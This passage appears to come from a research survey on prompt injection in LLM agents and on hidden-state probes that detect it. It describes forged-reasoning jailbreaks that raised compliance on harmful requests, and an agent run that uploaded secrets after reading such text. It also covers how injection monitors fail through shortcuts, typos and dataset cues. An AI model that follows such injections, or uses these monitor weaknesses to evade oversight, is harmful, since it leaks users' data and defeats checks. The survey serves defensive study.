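In a second set of attacks, Ye and colleagues imitated a more trusted role than the user. To each of the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, they added text that resembled the model's own private reasoning and that concluded the request was allowed. Six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of the requests when they were sent alone or with standard jailbreaks, but with about 60% on average when the forged reasoning was added. Individual GPT-5 models complied with between 17% and 52%.

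Forged arguments with absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. If the model had examined the text as an outsider's argument, it should have rejected the absurd ones far more often. The result fits the idea that the model accepted the conclusion as its own.

The main causal evidence comes from removing the forgeries' style. Ye and colleagues had another language model rewrite each one in ordinary prose while preserving its argument, and the attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, the original forgeries averaged 79% CoTness, higher than the model's genuine reasoning at 68%. After the rewrite, their average CoTness fell to 29% and their Userness rose to 63%, so the probe now mostly assigned them to their true source.

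Because the researchers changed the style themselves, the drop in success is an effect of the rewriting and not only a correlation. A rewrite might also have made the argument less convincing, but this is an unlikely explanation when absurd arguments work as well as plausible ones. Smaller changes had smaller effects. Normalising only the sentence structure reduced success from 61% to 26%, and replacing a single characteristic phrase reduced it to 42%. (The paper gives 61% both as the average over six models and as the figure for gpt-oss-20b, for which it elsewhere reports more than 80%.)

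Ye and colleagues also combined the original and rewritten forgeries, 626 in all, and grouped them by CoTness. The attack success rate rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. This apparent dose-response curve is weaker evidence than the agent result because the original forgeries had both higher CoTness and higher success than the rewritten ones. Combining the two sets would produce a rising curve even if CoTness and success were unrelated within each set.

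The rewriting experiment shows that style affects both an injection's success and the role reading, but not whether style affects success by changing the role reading. A more direct test would keep the text fixed and change the hidden states along the direction for a role, as Zhao and colleagues did with harmfulness and refusal. If lowering Userness this way made an agent ignore an injection it would otherwise obey, the case that role confusion causes injections to succeed would be much stronger.

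### An unheeded warning or a mistaken speaker

There are two accounts of why a model obeys an injection that its hidden states encode. One is the knowledge-action gap, in which the model registers a threat but follows the injection anyway. The other is that the model represents the injected text as the words of a trusted speaker, and so follows it. An email assistant might therefore forward the sales figures despite registering the attack, or because it represents the injected instruction as coming from its user.

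| | Threat registered but not acted on | Injection taken for a trusted speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Point of failure | Between the threat signal and the action | In the role assigned to the text |
| Signal in successful attacks | A clear threat signal despite obedience | Higher Userness or CoTness than in failed attacks |
| Same command, made to sound less like a trusted role | Success changes little if the threat signal and its link to action stay the same | Success falls |
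| Remedy to try first | Connect the existing signal to a refusal or a warning | Make the true source of the text clearer inside the model |

The style and template experiments favour the second account, because changes in apparent speaker went with large changes in how often injections succeeded. The first account has less direct support than it may seem to. TaskTracker's distances were about the same for executed and ignored injections, and exposure probes work on agents that go on to obey the injection. These results show that the models encode an injected instruction, but not that they represent it as a threat. If a model mistook the injection for a new user request, its hidden state would also change, and a probe could detect that.

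Role confusion might produce part of the exposure signal. Text that sounds like a user is unusual inside a tool result, so a probe trained on injected and clean results could learn to detect that mismatch. Ye and colleagues propose using the mismatch between the tag and the perceived role to detect injections. If exposure probes already rely on it, some of their high scores would come from the injections the model is most likely to obey.

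Both accounts can be true of the same model, because the two kinds of probe measure different things in different places. Dong and colleagues read the hidden state at the start of the agent's turn, while Ye and colleagues read it at the tokens of the injected command. A model could represent the command as coming from the user and still show signs a few tokens later that something is wrong with it. Similarly, a person can believe that an email is from their manager and still find the request suspicious.

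One agent run that Ye and colleagues published comes close to this combination. The user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the web page. After reading the page, the agent noted in its reasoning that uploading secrets was not allowed, but then accepted the forged reasoning's conclusion and sent the file. It recognised that the action was forbidden but not that an attacker had written the text. Across the 100 attacks of this kind, Userness averaged 51% for the injected command and CoTness averaged 84% for the forged reasoning, even though both arrived in a tool's output.

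To separate the accounts, researchers would need to measure Userness and the threat signal in the same runs, using a threat measure that doesn't respond to just any instruction. If obedience rose with Userness among injections with equally strong threat signals, the perceived speaker would be affecting obedience independently of the threat signal. If many successful attacks showed low Userness and a high threat signal, role confusion could not explain those cases, and the failure would have to occur between the signal and the model's action.

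## What probes can learn instead of the injection

Training adjusts a linear probe to reduce its errors, and any difference between the two classes of training example can help. Take an example with label y, which is 1 for an injected text and 0 for a clean one. One training step changes the weight on the number h_i in the hidden state in proportion to

(y − σ(z)) · h_i

where σ(z) is the probability that the probe currently gives. A number that tends to be higher in the injected examples therefore gains weight, whatever it represents. If every injected email in the training set arrived late in a conversation, a number that tracks the length of the conversation could serve as well as one that tracks the attack. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut.

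Held-out data exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on that data. If injected emails appear late in the input in both the training and test sets, a probe that has learned position will still score well on texts it has never seen, and its reliance on position will not be visible in the score. Testing on new attack wordings or new applications does not help if the injections are placed by the same procedure.

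### Seven numbers that ignore the model

The exposure probes described earlier learn only from attacked runs. The positives are moments that follow an injected tool result, and the negatives are the other moments in those runs. Kale and Vishwanath call this the standard evaluation. Positives usually also differ from negatives in when they occur and how much text the agent has just read, so a probe could learn those differences instead of the injection.

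To find out how much these differences reveal, they fitted a logistic regression on seven numbers that require no access to the model. Four describe the position in the conversation: the step number, the number of messages so far, the number of tool results so far, and whether the latest message is a tool result. The other three are the lengths of the prompt, the latest tool result, and all tool results combined.

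This baseline reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 when the training and test runs used the same four AgentDojo applications but mostly different tasks ("seen applications"). It reached 0.91 to 0.96 when Kale and Vishwanath trained on two applications and tested on the other two ("new applications"). Standard probes on six open models scored 0.97 to 1.00. The four position numbers alone gave 0.80 to 0.86, and the lengths accounted for the rest of the baseline's score, because an injection usually makes a tool result longer.

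Because the baseline reaches a similar score, a probe's score of 0.95 in this evaluation is no evidence that it has detected an injection. The baseline doesn't prove that the probes use position or length, since two classifiers can reach similar scores in different ways. Those cues come from the way AgentDojo places its attacks, and real traffic may not contain them.

### Five versions of the same moment

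A fairer test compares the attack with harmless text at the same point in the same conversation. Kale and Vishwanath built five test cases for each point. The five below are from the banking task, where the agent has just opened the December bill it is supposed to pay.

| Test case | What the agent reads in addition to the bill | Should the probe flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | A formatted message, signed with the user's name, ordering a transaction that includes the name of the user's music streaming service | Yes |
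| Plain-text attack | The same order without the greeting, signature or formatting | Yes |
| Clean twin | Nothing | No |
| Harmless look-alike | The formatted, signed message, now announcing that a planning review has moved to Friday | No |
| Harmless instruction | A request to bring a laptop to Thursday's workshop | No |

The last case is a real instruction, but it is meant for a human reader. Kale and Vishwanath count a text as an injection only if it instructs the agent to do something other than what its user requested.

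The clean twin of an attacked prompt comes from a separate run of the same task without the injection, so the two prompts could also differ in other ways. As a check, the tool calls of clean runs on four models were replayed with the injection inserted. The resulting prompt matched the attacked prompt token for token in 85% to 89% of pairs.

The standard probe did much worse on these comparisons. In seen applications, its median AUROC over the six models was 0.99 in the standard evaluation but 0.87 for ranking real attacks above their clean twins. At the default threshold of 0.5, it flagged 80% of the clean twins, 98% of the look-alikes and 90% of the harmless instructions. In new applications, its AUROC against clean twins was 0.90, and it flagged 70% of the clean twins, 94% of the look-alikes and 82% of the harmless instructions.

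The AUROC can still be 0.87 because it doesn't depend on the threshold. The standard training data contains no clean runs, so little in it would train the probe to score an ordinary bill below 0.5 at that moment. The 90% alarm rate for harmless instructions is also hard to interpret. The probe flags 80% of the same moments when nothing has been added, so most of the alarms on harmless instructions might have occurred without them.

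Results for individual models varied widely around the medians. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold to flag 5% of clean twins in seen applications, the standard probe caught 90% of the real attacks on gpt-oss-20b but only 7% on Qwen3.5-9B. Both probes had scored 0.99 in the standard evaluation.

Other researchers have also found lower scores with matched controls. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* put injected and benign texts into the same prompt template, and its adaptation of the exposure probe reached an overall AUROC of 0.836 on a Qwen model and 0.683 on a Gemma model. The models and attacks also differed from those used with the original probe, so shortcuts may explain only part of the drop.

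### Training with matched negatives

If a probe learns whatever separates its classes, changing the negatives should change what it learns. For each formatted attack in the training runs, Kale and Vishwanath added its clean twin and a harmless look-alike as negatives. They also added all the other moments of the clean runs as negatives, and included the plain-text attacks as positives so that formatting alone would not predict the label. They left the harmless instructions out of training.

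They also replaced the standard probe's training recipe with a logistic regression that penalises large weights more heavily (stronger regularisation). They trained this classifier on the standard data too, to separate the effect of the new recipe from that of the new data. The table gives medians over the six models, with the flagged shares measured at the default threshold.

| Setting and training | AUROC against clean twins | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged | Plain-text attacks flagged |
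|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen: standard probe | 0.87 | 80% | 98% | 90% | 98% |
| Seen: new classifier, standard data | 0.92 | 59% | 95% | 81% | 97% |
| Seen: new classifier, matched negatives | 0.98 | 17% | 11% | 33% | 96% |
| New: standard probe | 0.90 | 70% | 94% | 82% | 95% |
| New: new classifier, standard data | 0.91 | 39% | 81% | 58% | 89% |
| New: new classifier, matched negatives | 0.92 | 6% | 10% | 15% | 58% |

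The classifier accounts for some of the improvement on clean twins, but the improvement on look-alikes in seen applications comes almost entirely from the data.

Each kind of negative example mainly removes one shortcut. With the classifier and layer held constant in seen applications, adding clean twins cut false alarms on clean twins from 57% to 22%, but on look-alikes only from 96% to 89%. Adding look-alikes instead cut false alarms to 12% on look-alikes and 37% on clean twins. With both added, the rates were 16% on clean twins and 9% on look-alikes. Adding an equal number of clean moments from other points in the conversation helped much less, leaving 45% of clean twins flagged. A company retraining its monitor therefore needs clean runs of the same tasks, because unrelated harmless traffic is a poor substitute.

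In new applications, the repaired probe flagged only 58% of plain-text attacks. Adding the look-alikes alone lowered detection of these attacks from 87% to 60%, while adding clean twins alone lowered it only to 76%. The look-alikes may have had a larger effect because they prevent the probe from relying on the formatted message. It would then have to rely on the attacker's request, and the requests in a new application are unfamiliar.

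The standard probe flagged 95% of plain-text attacks, but it also flagged 70% of their clean twins, which are the same moments with no attack present. The repaired probe is better at ranking plain-text attacks above clean twins, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.78 for the standard probe. However, its scores are lower overall in new applications, so many attacks that it ranks correctly still score below 0.5.

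The repaired probe can still rely on some shortcuts. All the look-alikes in training used the same formatted message. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices behind "TODO:" or a fake system-message marker instead, the repaired probe flagged 49% of them in applications it was trained on and 21% in new ones. AgentDojo also reuses one attacker account in each application, so a probe tested on its training applications might recognise the account number. New applications have different accounts, so the AUROC of 0.92 there cannot depend on this cue.

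A filter that doesn't use hidden states also benefited from the new data. Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on the words and word pairs in the latest tool result, giving more weight to distinctive ones. With matched negatives, it flagged only 4% of look-alikes in seen applications and ranked real attacks above their clean twins with an AUROC of 0.99 in both settings. Detecting AgentDojo's formatted attacks evidently doesn't require a language model's hidden states. The probe ranked plain-text attacks in new applications better than the word filter did, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.78.

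### The cost of a false alarm

A company would probably use such a probe as a first filter, which sends suspicious tool results to a slower check by a second language model. A false alarm then costs one unnecessary check, which takes about a second in published examples. Suppose an agent reads a million tool results, of which 1% contain attacks. That leaves 990,000 clean results, and a false-alarm rate of 1% produces

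990,000 × 0.01 = 9,900 needless checks

or nearly three hours of checking. Even if the probe catches all 10,000 attacks, about half of its alarms are false.

The 80% false-alarm rate on clean twins doesn't belong in this calculation, because ordinary traffic includes many moments besides those at which injections arrive. Clean twins come only from those moments, where a probe that relies on position is most likely to go wrong. At the default threshold, the standard probe flagged 18% to 35% of normal tool results in seen applications, depending on the model, and the repaired probe flagged 3% to 14%. For the traffic in the example, Kale and Vishwanath estimate a median of 315,000 checks (about 88 hours) with the standard probe and 74,000 (about 21 hours) with the repaired one.

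A sensible operator would choose a stricter threshold, which hides much of the shortcut. Kale and Vishwanath also tested a threshold that flags 1% of normal tool results in the training applications. At that threshold, the standard probe flagged 22% of look-alikes in seen applications, down from 98%. It caught 79% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, while the repaired probe caught 95% with about the same number of checks. The new classifier already caught 91% without the matched negatives, but needed about twice as many checks. These catch rates are based on 48 to 163 successful attacks per model, and the repaired probe's lead over the standard one was statistically clear on only three of the six models.

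In new applications, which probe does better depends on how the operator sets the threshold. With the threshold from the training applications, the standard probe caught 80% of successful attacks with about 60,000 checks per million, and the repaired probe caught 82% with about 37,000. With a threshold set on the new application's own normal traffic, the standard probe caught 87% and the repaired probe caught 74%, with a similar number of checks. For most models, the attacks that the repaired probe missed in this test were mainly ones that the agent had ignored.

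The balance could shift toward the repaired probe if the application's traffic contains many requests between people. If a quarter of normal tool results in a new application contained a harmless instruction, Kale and Vishwanath project 54,000 checks per million for the standard probe and 33,000 for the repaired one, using the application's own threshold. They calculated these figures from their test cases, not from real traffic.

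### Gibberish banners on a web page

Kale and Vishwanath built on *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, an earlier case study of prompt injection by Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026). The study tests Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both screenshots and text, on 80 recorded web-browsing tasks. Li, Fan and Zhuang placed injections in a banner drawn over the screenshot, in the page's underlying text, or in a tool result. Linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.998 for the banners, but only 0.705 and 0.771 for the two kinds of text injection.

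They then replaced the malicious banner with three alternatives in the same place on the same screenshot, and scored them with the original probe.

| Banner | AUROC against clean screens | AUROC of the malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Gibberish of the same length | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

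The probe separated gibberish from clean screens as well as it separated attacks from clean screens, but it distinguished attacks from gibberish only at about chance. Its near-perfect score on attacks versus clean screens therefore doesn't depend on detecting a malicious instruction. The probe responded strongly to text in a banner and much less to the coloured box. Li and colleagues leave open the possibility that meaning plays a part, since the malicious banners tended to score above the harmless instructions. They used only five different harmless instructions and 20 test tasks, and the gibberish kept some of the attacks' typography.

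For the injections in text, a baseline using the step number, the total number of steps, the prompt length and the change in prompt length scored a perfect 1.000. The change is measured against the clean version of the same step, so it is zero for every clean example and positive for every attack. Li and colleagues point out that their construction guarantees the perfect score and that a working monitor would not have access to the change in prompt length. The seven statistics used by Kale and Vishwanath are a stronger test because a monitor could obtain all of them from an ordinary conversation.

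A rougher comparison is more informative about the text injections. Li and colleagues compared each attack with harmless text of similar length in the same place, and the probes scored the harmless text higher in 70% of tasks for page text and 85% for tool results.

### Shortcuts from datasets and phrasing

When researchers combine many public datasets, the source of a text can reveal its label. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combines 18 datasets containing injections, jailbreaks, harmful requests, attempts to extract hidden information, and harmless text. Some of the datasets are entirely malicious and others entirely benign, so a probe trained on them can learn that messages formatted like the Enron company's emails are safe, without learning anything about attacks. The hidden states do contain information about the source, since a classifier trained on them named the correct dataset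 89% of the time.

Fomin compared two ways of testing a probe. Ordinary cross-validation divides the examples at random, so the same datasets appear in training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation trains the probe on all the datasets but one and tests it on the one left out. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 with cross-validation and 0.912 with leave-one-dataset-out evaluation. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

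Pooled scores also hide failures on particular kinds of injection. When the probes were trained without InjecAgent, the one on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks, while the one on Qwen3.5-2B detected none. These rates depend on a fixed threshold, so the Qwen probe might still score attacks higher than clean texts.

Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Removing the directions that best identified the datasets made the probe slightly worse, which suggests that information about the source overlaps with information about the attack. A new dataset may also contain attacks that are harder or different.

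Seven standard remedies failed to close the gap, but changing the prompt helped a little. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) tested probes on jailbreaks, injections and ordinary chat, leaving out one dataset each time. After the user's message, David and Fomin added an instruction asking the model to classify that message, and they read the hidden state at the end of the instruction. Asking for "malicious" or "benign" raised the AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B, and asking for an unexplained "A" or "B" raised it by 3.6. The improvement in ranking evidently doesn't depend on telling the model to look for malice, although the meaningful labels gave better detection at a strict threshold.

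Probes for harmful requests have a similar problem with phrasing. In *False Sense of Security* (2025; Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, 2026), Wang, Wei and colleagues trained each probe on one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless instructions, but did not study prompt injection. Each probe was more than 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same collections. On two other collections of harmful requests, probes on seven models recognised between 0% and 43%. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was usually more than 95% accurate on the original collections.

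They then had GPT-4o make the requests harmless while keeping their structure, such as by changing a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these rewrites as harmful. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes classified 83% to 100% of the texts as harmless. Like the harmless look-alike in an agent's tool result, the bread question keeps the form of the attack without the harm.

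The experiment by Wang and colleagues is a severe test of this way of training a probe, but it is weaker evidence about the hidden states themselves. When each class comes from a single collection, any feature of that collection's style predicts the label perfectly. The steering experiments by Zhao and colleagues are evidence that models encode harmfulness in a form that affects their answers, even if a probe trained on narrow data learns something else.

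### Ordinary typos

A probe can also fail because its output depends on details unrelated to the attack. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B to separate benign messages from a mixture of injections, jailbreaks, harmful requests and scams. They made an average of 3.3 small changes to each test message, such as adding a neighbouring-key typo or replacing a question mark with a full stop.

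The AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.998 to 0.9925, but the share of attacks caught at a 1% false alarm rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Out of 10,000 attacks, the probe would miss 1,460 instead of 260.

The position of the typo explains much of the effect. A typo turned the hidden state at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but the change faded to less than 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens. The probe read the last token of the message, so typos near the end affected it most. When David and colleagues added a short fixed text after the message and read the probe there, the loss shrank from 12 points to 0.6. Training on messages with typos instead left a loss of 3.7 points.

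The exposure probes for agents read the hidden state a few formatting tokens after the tool result, which may give them some of the same protection. This is a guess, because the typo experiment tested probes only on users' messages.

### How far the replies answer the objection

Dong and colleagues respond directly to the banner case study. They point out that the gap between training and strict-test scores on Qwen3-8B narrows as the training set grows, which they take as a sign that the probe relies less on shortcuts.

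This is reasonable evidence that a probe hasn't memorised 80 browsing tasks or the vocabulary of one application. It doesn't rule out that the probe relies on position and length, because those cues are the same in training and in the strict test. The seven-number baseline uses nothing but shortcuts and still loses only a few points in new applications, so a probe that relied on shortcuts common to all of AgentDojo could also show a small gap.

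The same probe transfers to other agent benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.965 on InjecAgent and AgentDyn combined, but this doesn't establish that it detects the injection itself either. Injections also lengthen tool results in those benchmarks, and a reading taken before any tool call is always negative. The result would be much stronger if the probe also beat a baseline that doesn't use the model on the same readings, or ranked the attacks above matched versions without the injection.

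TaskTracker has a better defence against position and length, because it compares two states within one conversation and its test set includes long clean texts. But subtracting the first state doesn't remove other shortcuts, because the difference captures every effect of the external text, including those of its formatting and commands. TaskTracker's controls address topic and the presence of a question, but none puts a harmless notice inside the wrapping of an attack. Fomin objects that Abdelnabi and colleagues trained and tested within the same datasets. This objection is only partly fair, because their clean test texts came from a different collection than the training paragraphs, and they also tested on more varied documents. The drop of about six points on those documents was not much smaller than the one Fomin found on Llama.

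The objection undermines the near-perfect scores, but other results still suggest that hidden states encode something about the injection. Against clean twins, the standard probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, well above the 0.5 expected by chance. The seven statistics reached 0.65 to 0.75 in the same comparison, where length was the main remaining cue. With better training data, the same kind of linear classifier reached 0.98 in applications it had seen and 0.92 in new ones, so the hidden states contained more information about the injection than the standard probe had used.

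It is still unclear what the probe detects, because a real attack differs from its clean twin in formatting, tone and the attacker's request. The plain-text attacks remove the formatting difference. In new applications, where the account numbers and tasks are also unfamiliar, the repaired probe ranked these attacks above their clean twins with an AUROC of 0.85. This is a more realistic estimate than 0.99 of how well these probes detect an unwanted request itself, but a filter that only counts words reached 0.78 on the same test.

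## What the probed signal represents, and when it counts as awareness

Even if the hidden states encode something about the attacker's request, they may not represent it as an attack. A probe could tell injected tool results from clean ones if the model represented "this tool result contains a command", "the user wants one more thing done" or "someone is attacking this system", but only the last is a representation of a threat.

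### Decodable, reportable and used

Saying that a model is aware of an injection could mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that a probe can decode information about the injection from the model's hidden states. A stronger claim is that the model can report this information, either in its reasoning or when asked. A third claim is that the model uses the information to choose an action, so changing the information inside the model would change what the model does.

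Suppose a probe on the email assistant gives a score of 0.95 after the supplier's message. When the user asks whether the message tried to redirect it, the assistant says no. It then forwards the sales figures, and would have done so even if researchers had erased the direction the probe reads. The information is decodable, but the assistant neither reports it nor uses it. Calling this "awareness" would be misleading. Fomin's classifier could usually identify the dataset a text came from, but few people would say that the model was aware of the dataset.

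A probe can detect an injection that an agent's written reasoning doesn't mention. Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had just read an injection and the probe had flagged it. They used GPT-5.4 to classify the agent's written reasoning and next action. In 196 turns (31%), the reasoning did not mention an injection, untrusted content or a conflict with the user's task, although in 26 of these the agent had written no reasoning at all. The classification does not record whether the agent then obeyed the injection, and an agent that doesn't mention an attack might still identify it if asked.

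It is hard to establish whether a model uses the information that a text is an attack. An agent that obeys an injection must use some of what its hidden states encode about it, or it could not pay the right account, but this doesn't show that the agent uses the information that the text is an attack. Obedience doesn't rule this out either, since the information might make the agent less likely to obey without stopping it every time. The best evidence would come from a steering experiment like the one by Zhao and colleagues.

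In the survey *AI Awareness*, Li and colleagues treat awareness as a measurable function, separate from consciousness. The most relevant of their four kinds is situational awareness. They adopt Endsley's definition, used in studies of pilots, which requires perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending their meaning and projecting what will happen next. To meet it, the email assistant would have to register the extra line, understand that it is a command from someone with no authority to give it, and foresee that obeying would send company data to an outsider. A probe for injection exposure could score well even if the model managed only the first step.

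For language models, the survey's definition of situational awareness includes detecting risks in the environment and adapting decisions to the situation. Its essential feature is an internal representation of the outside world that enables informed decisions. Information that a probe can decode would meet this standard only if the model could also act on it. The standard doesn't require self-reflection, and the survey rates autonomous vehicles high on situational awareness. Li and colleagues also warn that attributing changes in behaviour to situational awareness too readily can make the explanation circular, so an agent's refusal to make an injected payment doesn't by itself show that it understood the attack.

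### Mind-Reader QA

To find out what their probes detect, Dong and colleagues compared the probe scores with the models' answers to questions about the same moments, a method they call Mind-Reader QA. Just before the agent responds, they insert a short first-person text at the start of its reasoning, as if the model were talking to itself. The text calls for "a compact internal diagnosis", gives two opposite statements labelled A and B, and stops where the choice should come. For example, A might be that prompt-injection risk is present and B that it is not.

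The model doesn't write out an answer. Dong and colleagues only read the probabilities that it assigns to A and B as the next token. Some models may prefer the first option whatever it says, so they ask each question twice, with the statements in the opposite order the second time. The model's "belief" in a statement is the average of the two results:

s = ½ × [P(A) when the statement is option A + P(B) when the statement is option B]

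If the model gives the statement a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.7 in the other, s is 0.8. A model that gave option A a probability of 0.9 regardless of content would score ½ × (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.5. Averaging therefore cancels a simple preference for one position.

They tested 128 statements on between about 20,000 and 33,000 readings per model. Of these statements, 96 concerned injections and 32 were unrelated controls, such as whether the user's request involved scheduling. Each statement receives an explanation score that combines two measures. The first, α, is the absolute value of the rank correlation between the model's belief and the probe's score. It is 1 if the two put the readings in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The second, γ, measures how well the belief predicts exposure without the probe. If G is the AUROC of that prediction, then

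γ = max(0, 2 × (G − 0.5))

B = √(α × γ)

For example, a statement with a rank correlation of 0.6 and an AUROC of 0.9 has γ = 2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.8, so its explanation score is √(0.6 × 0.8), or about 0.69. If the belief predicted exposure only at chance (an AUROC of 0.5), γ and the explanation score would both be 0, however closely the belief followed the probe.

### Which statements ranked first

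The table paraphrases the top-ranked statement for each model and compares it with the plain statement "Prompt-injection risk is present".

| Model | Top-ranked statement | Score | Rank of the plain risk statement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | A tool output contains a directive about how to respond | 0.613 | 4 | 0.571 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Untrusted content addresses the assistant directly | 0.433 | 4 | 0.333 |
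| Qwen3.5-9B | The input tries to make the model leak its prompt or instructions | 0.591 | 19 | 0.464 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | A tool output contains a directive about how to respond | 0.558 | 28 | 0.405 |
| GPT-oss-20B | A tool result appears to contain malicious instructions | 0.482 | 3 | 0.405 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Injected instructions may be influencing the planned response | 0.668 | 87 | 0.464 |
| GLM-5.2 | Injected instructions may be influencing the planned response | 0.686 | 8 | 0.631 |
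| Kimi-K3 | The model may be about to follow embedded instructions instead of the user's task | 0.706 | 4 | 0.673 |

The plain risk statement ranked between 3rd and 87th. On two Qwen models, the best match was a statement about a directive in a tool output, which Dong and colleagues connect with role confusion. Such a directive need not be hostile, and the landlord's notice in AgentDojo contains one. The best match on GPT-oss-20B does mention malice. On Gemma-4-31B, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3, the three models with the lowest attack success rates, the best match concerned the injection's effect on the model's own plan.

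Dong and colleagues conclude that the probes capture more than a general belief that an injection is present, and that what they capture differs between models. The ranks make these differences look larger than they are. The plain risk statement ranked third on GPT-oss-20B with a score of 0.405. On Gemma it scored higher, at 0.464, but ranked 87th because many other statements scored even higher.

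Some of those statements had nothing to do with injections. On Gemma, the statement that the user wants a translation or language editing ranked 42nd, with a score of 0.564. On Qwen3.5-2B, the statement that the conversation contains specific numbers or quantities ranked third, ahead of the plain risk statement. So a high score doesn't establish that the probe detects what the statement describes. Gemma's unusual conversation format may explain part of its result. The tokens before the inserted question depend on whether a tool result came last, and this difference could shift the answers to many questions at once.

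The correlation between belief and probe is also less informative than it looks. Any two scores that predict exposure will correlate, even if they have nothing else in common. If they are unrelated among the positive readings and also among the negative ones, the expected rank correlation is

ρ = 12 × p × (1 − p) × (G_probe − 0.5) × (G_belief − 0.5)

where p is the share of positive readings. On Qwen3-8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.976, and the belief in the top-ranked statement had one of 0.947. If 18% of the readings were positive, as in the strict test, the formula gives 0.38. The measured correlation was 0.42, so nearly all of it could come from the fact that both scores predict exposure.

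For the plain risk statement on Kimi-K3, the same calculation gives 0.37, but the measured correlation was 0.56, so the belief and the probe have more in common than their correlation with the label. Both might also track a sense of threat, or simply how far the conversation has progressed.

### Beliefs as predictors of exposure

The beliefs were good predictors by themselves. On seven of the eight models, the best injection-related statement predicted exposure with an AUROC between 0.837 and 0.947. On Qwen3.5-2B, the best statement reached only 0.753, although the probe on that model scored 0.979. This small model also put less probability on A and B than the other models, about 92% on average, which makes its answers noisier. Dong and colleagues suggest that the model may encode the concepts poorly or their method may work badly at this size.

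The published values of γ correspond to AUROCs for the plain risk statement ranging from 0.73 on Qwen3.5-2B to 0.91 on Kimi-K3. So when the question mentions the risk explicitly, the models' answers distinguish injected readings from others to a considerable degree.

This seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' finding that a language model did no better than chance when asked whether a text contained a hidden instruction. The two studies used different models and texts, and also different measures. Wen and colleagues counted correct answers, while an AUROC depends only on ranking, so a model could rank every injected text above every clean one and still answer "no" each time. A good belief score is therefore weaker evidence of recognition than an explicit report.

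The AUROCs share the weakness Kale and Vishwanath found in the standard evaluation of probes. For example, before the agent has called any tool, a model can reject the statement that a tool output contains a directive because there is no tool output yet. A comparison with clean twins would show how much of the score depends on the injection.

### Whether the question prompts the belief

An accurate answer to a question about prompt injection shows that the model can identify the injection when asked, but not that it had already done so. The question itself may introduce the idea of an attack, and the model can attend back to the tool result and reassess it while processing the question. The probe instead reads a state that the model computed before the question appeared.

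The question can't produce a high AUROC by itself, because its wording is the same for injected and clean readings. If it only made the model more suspicious in general, the belief would rise for both and the ranking would change little. The information that separates them must come from the conversation, but the question may determine how the model interprets it, for example by leading the model to treat an extra request as an attack.

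The correlation with the probe doesn't show that the probed state affects the model's later answer, since the model could compute both separately from the same text. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their results can depend on the wording and choice of statements, and don't establish what drives the model's behaviour.

One way to test this would be to stop the question's tokens from attending to the tool result, so the answer could use only information that later tokens had already gathered. Another would be to change the hidden state along the probe's direction before asking the question. If the belief in an attack then rose or fell, the model would at least be using the probed signal to answer.

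### The Jacobian lens

In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which reads concepts from a model's hidden states without asking the model anything. (A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how small changes in one set of numbers affect another.) *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* describes the lens as translating hidden states from intermediate layers into words from the model's vocabulary. These words represent concepts the model could express later, whether or not it does. In the email example, the lens might return "injection" or "suspicious" while the assistant writes an ordinary summary.

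Gurnee and colleagues report a case of this kind with Claude Opus 4.5. The model received suspicious search results, and the lens indicated that it had identified them as a prompt injection, although its output never mentioned one. This is more direct evidence of recognition than a high probe score, because the lens is not a classifier trained on injection labels and nobody had asked the model a question that suggested the answer.

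However, it is a single qualitative case, so it can't show how often models silently identify injections, or how often the same words appear when the text is harmless. A useful control would be a search result that discusses prompt injection without containing an injection, since the topic alone might bring up those words.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* used the lens in a larger test, with 2,000 attacks and 1,000 benign prompts for each of two models. A probe built on the lens's output separated attacks from benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.811 on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.711 on Gemma-4-26B-A4B. The separation was far from perfect, even though the probe could also use states from the model's response. The probe was also fitted to injection labels, so it lacks the lens's main advantage as evidence of what the model represents.

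The same paper proposes two terms. "Recognition awareness" means that the model represents an instruction as suspicious or as conflicting with the user's task. "Influence awareness" means that the instruction is entering the model's plan or has gained undue authority. The distinction is useful for designing detectors, but the second term uses "awareness" loosely. It would apply to an agent that simply obeys an injected instruction, even if the model doesn't represent anything as wrong.

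### Verbalised states in medical models

Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) translated hidden states into whole sentences in *What the model knows but does not say*, using a natural-language autoencoder made of two models trained together. A verbaliser describes a hidden state in words, and a reconstructor tries to rebuild the state from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the state, but training doesn't directly reward true descriptions.

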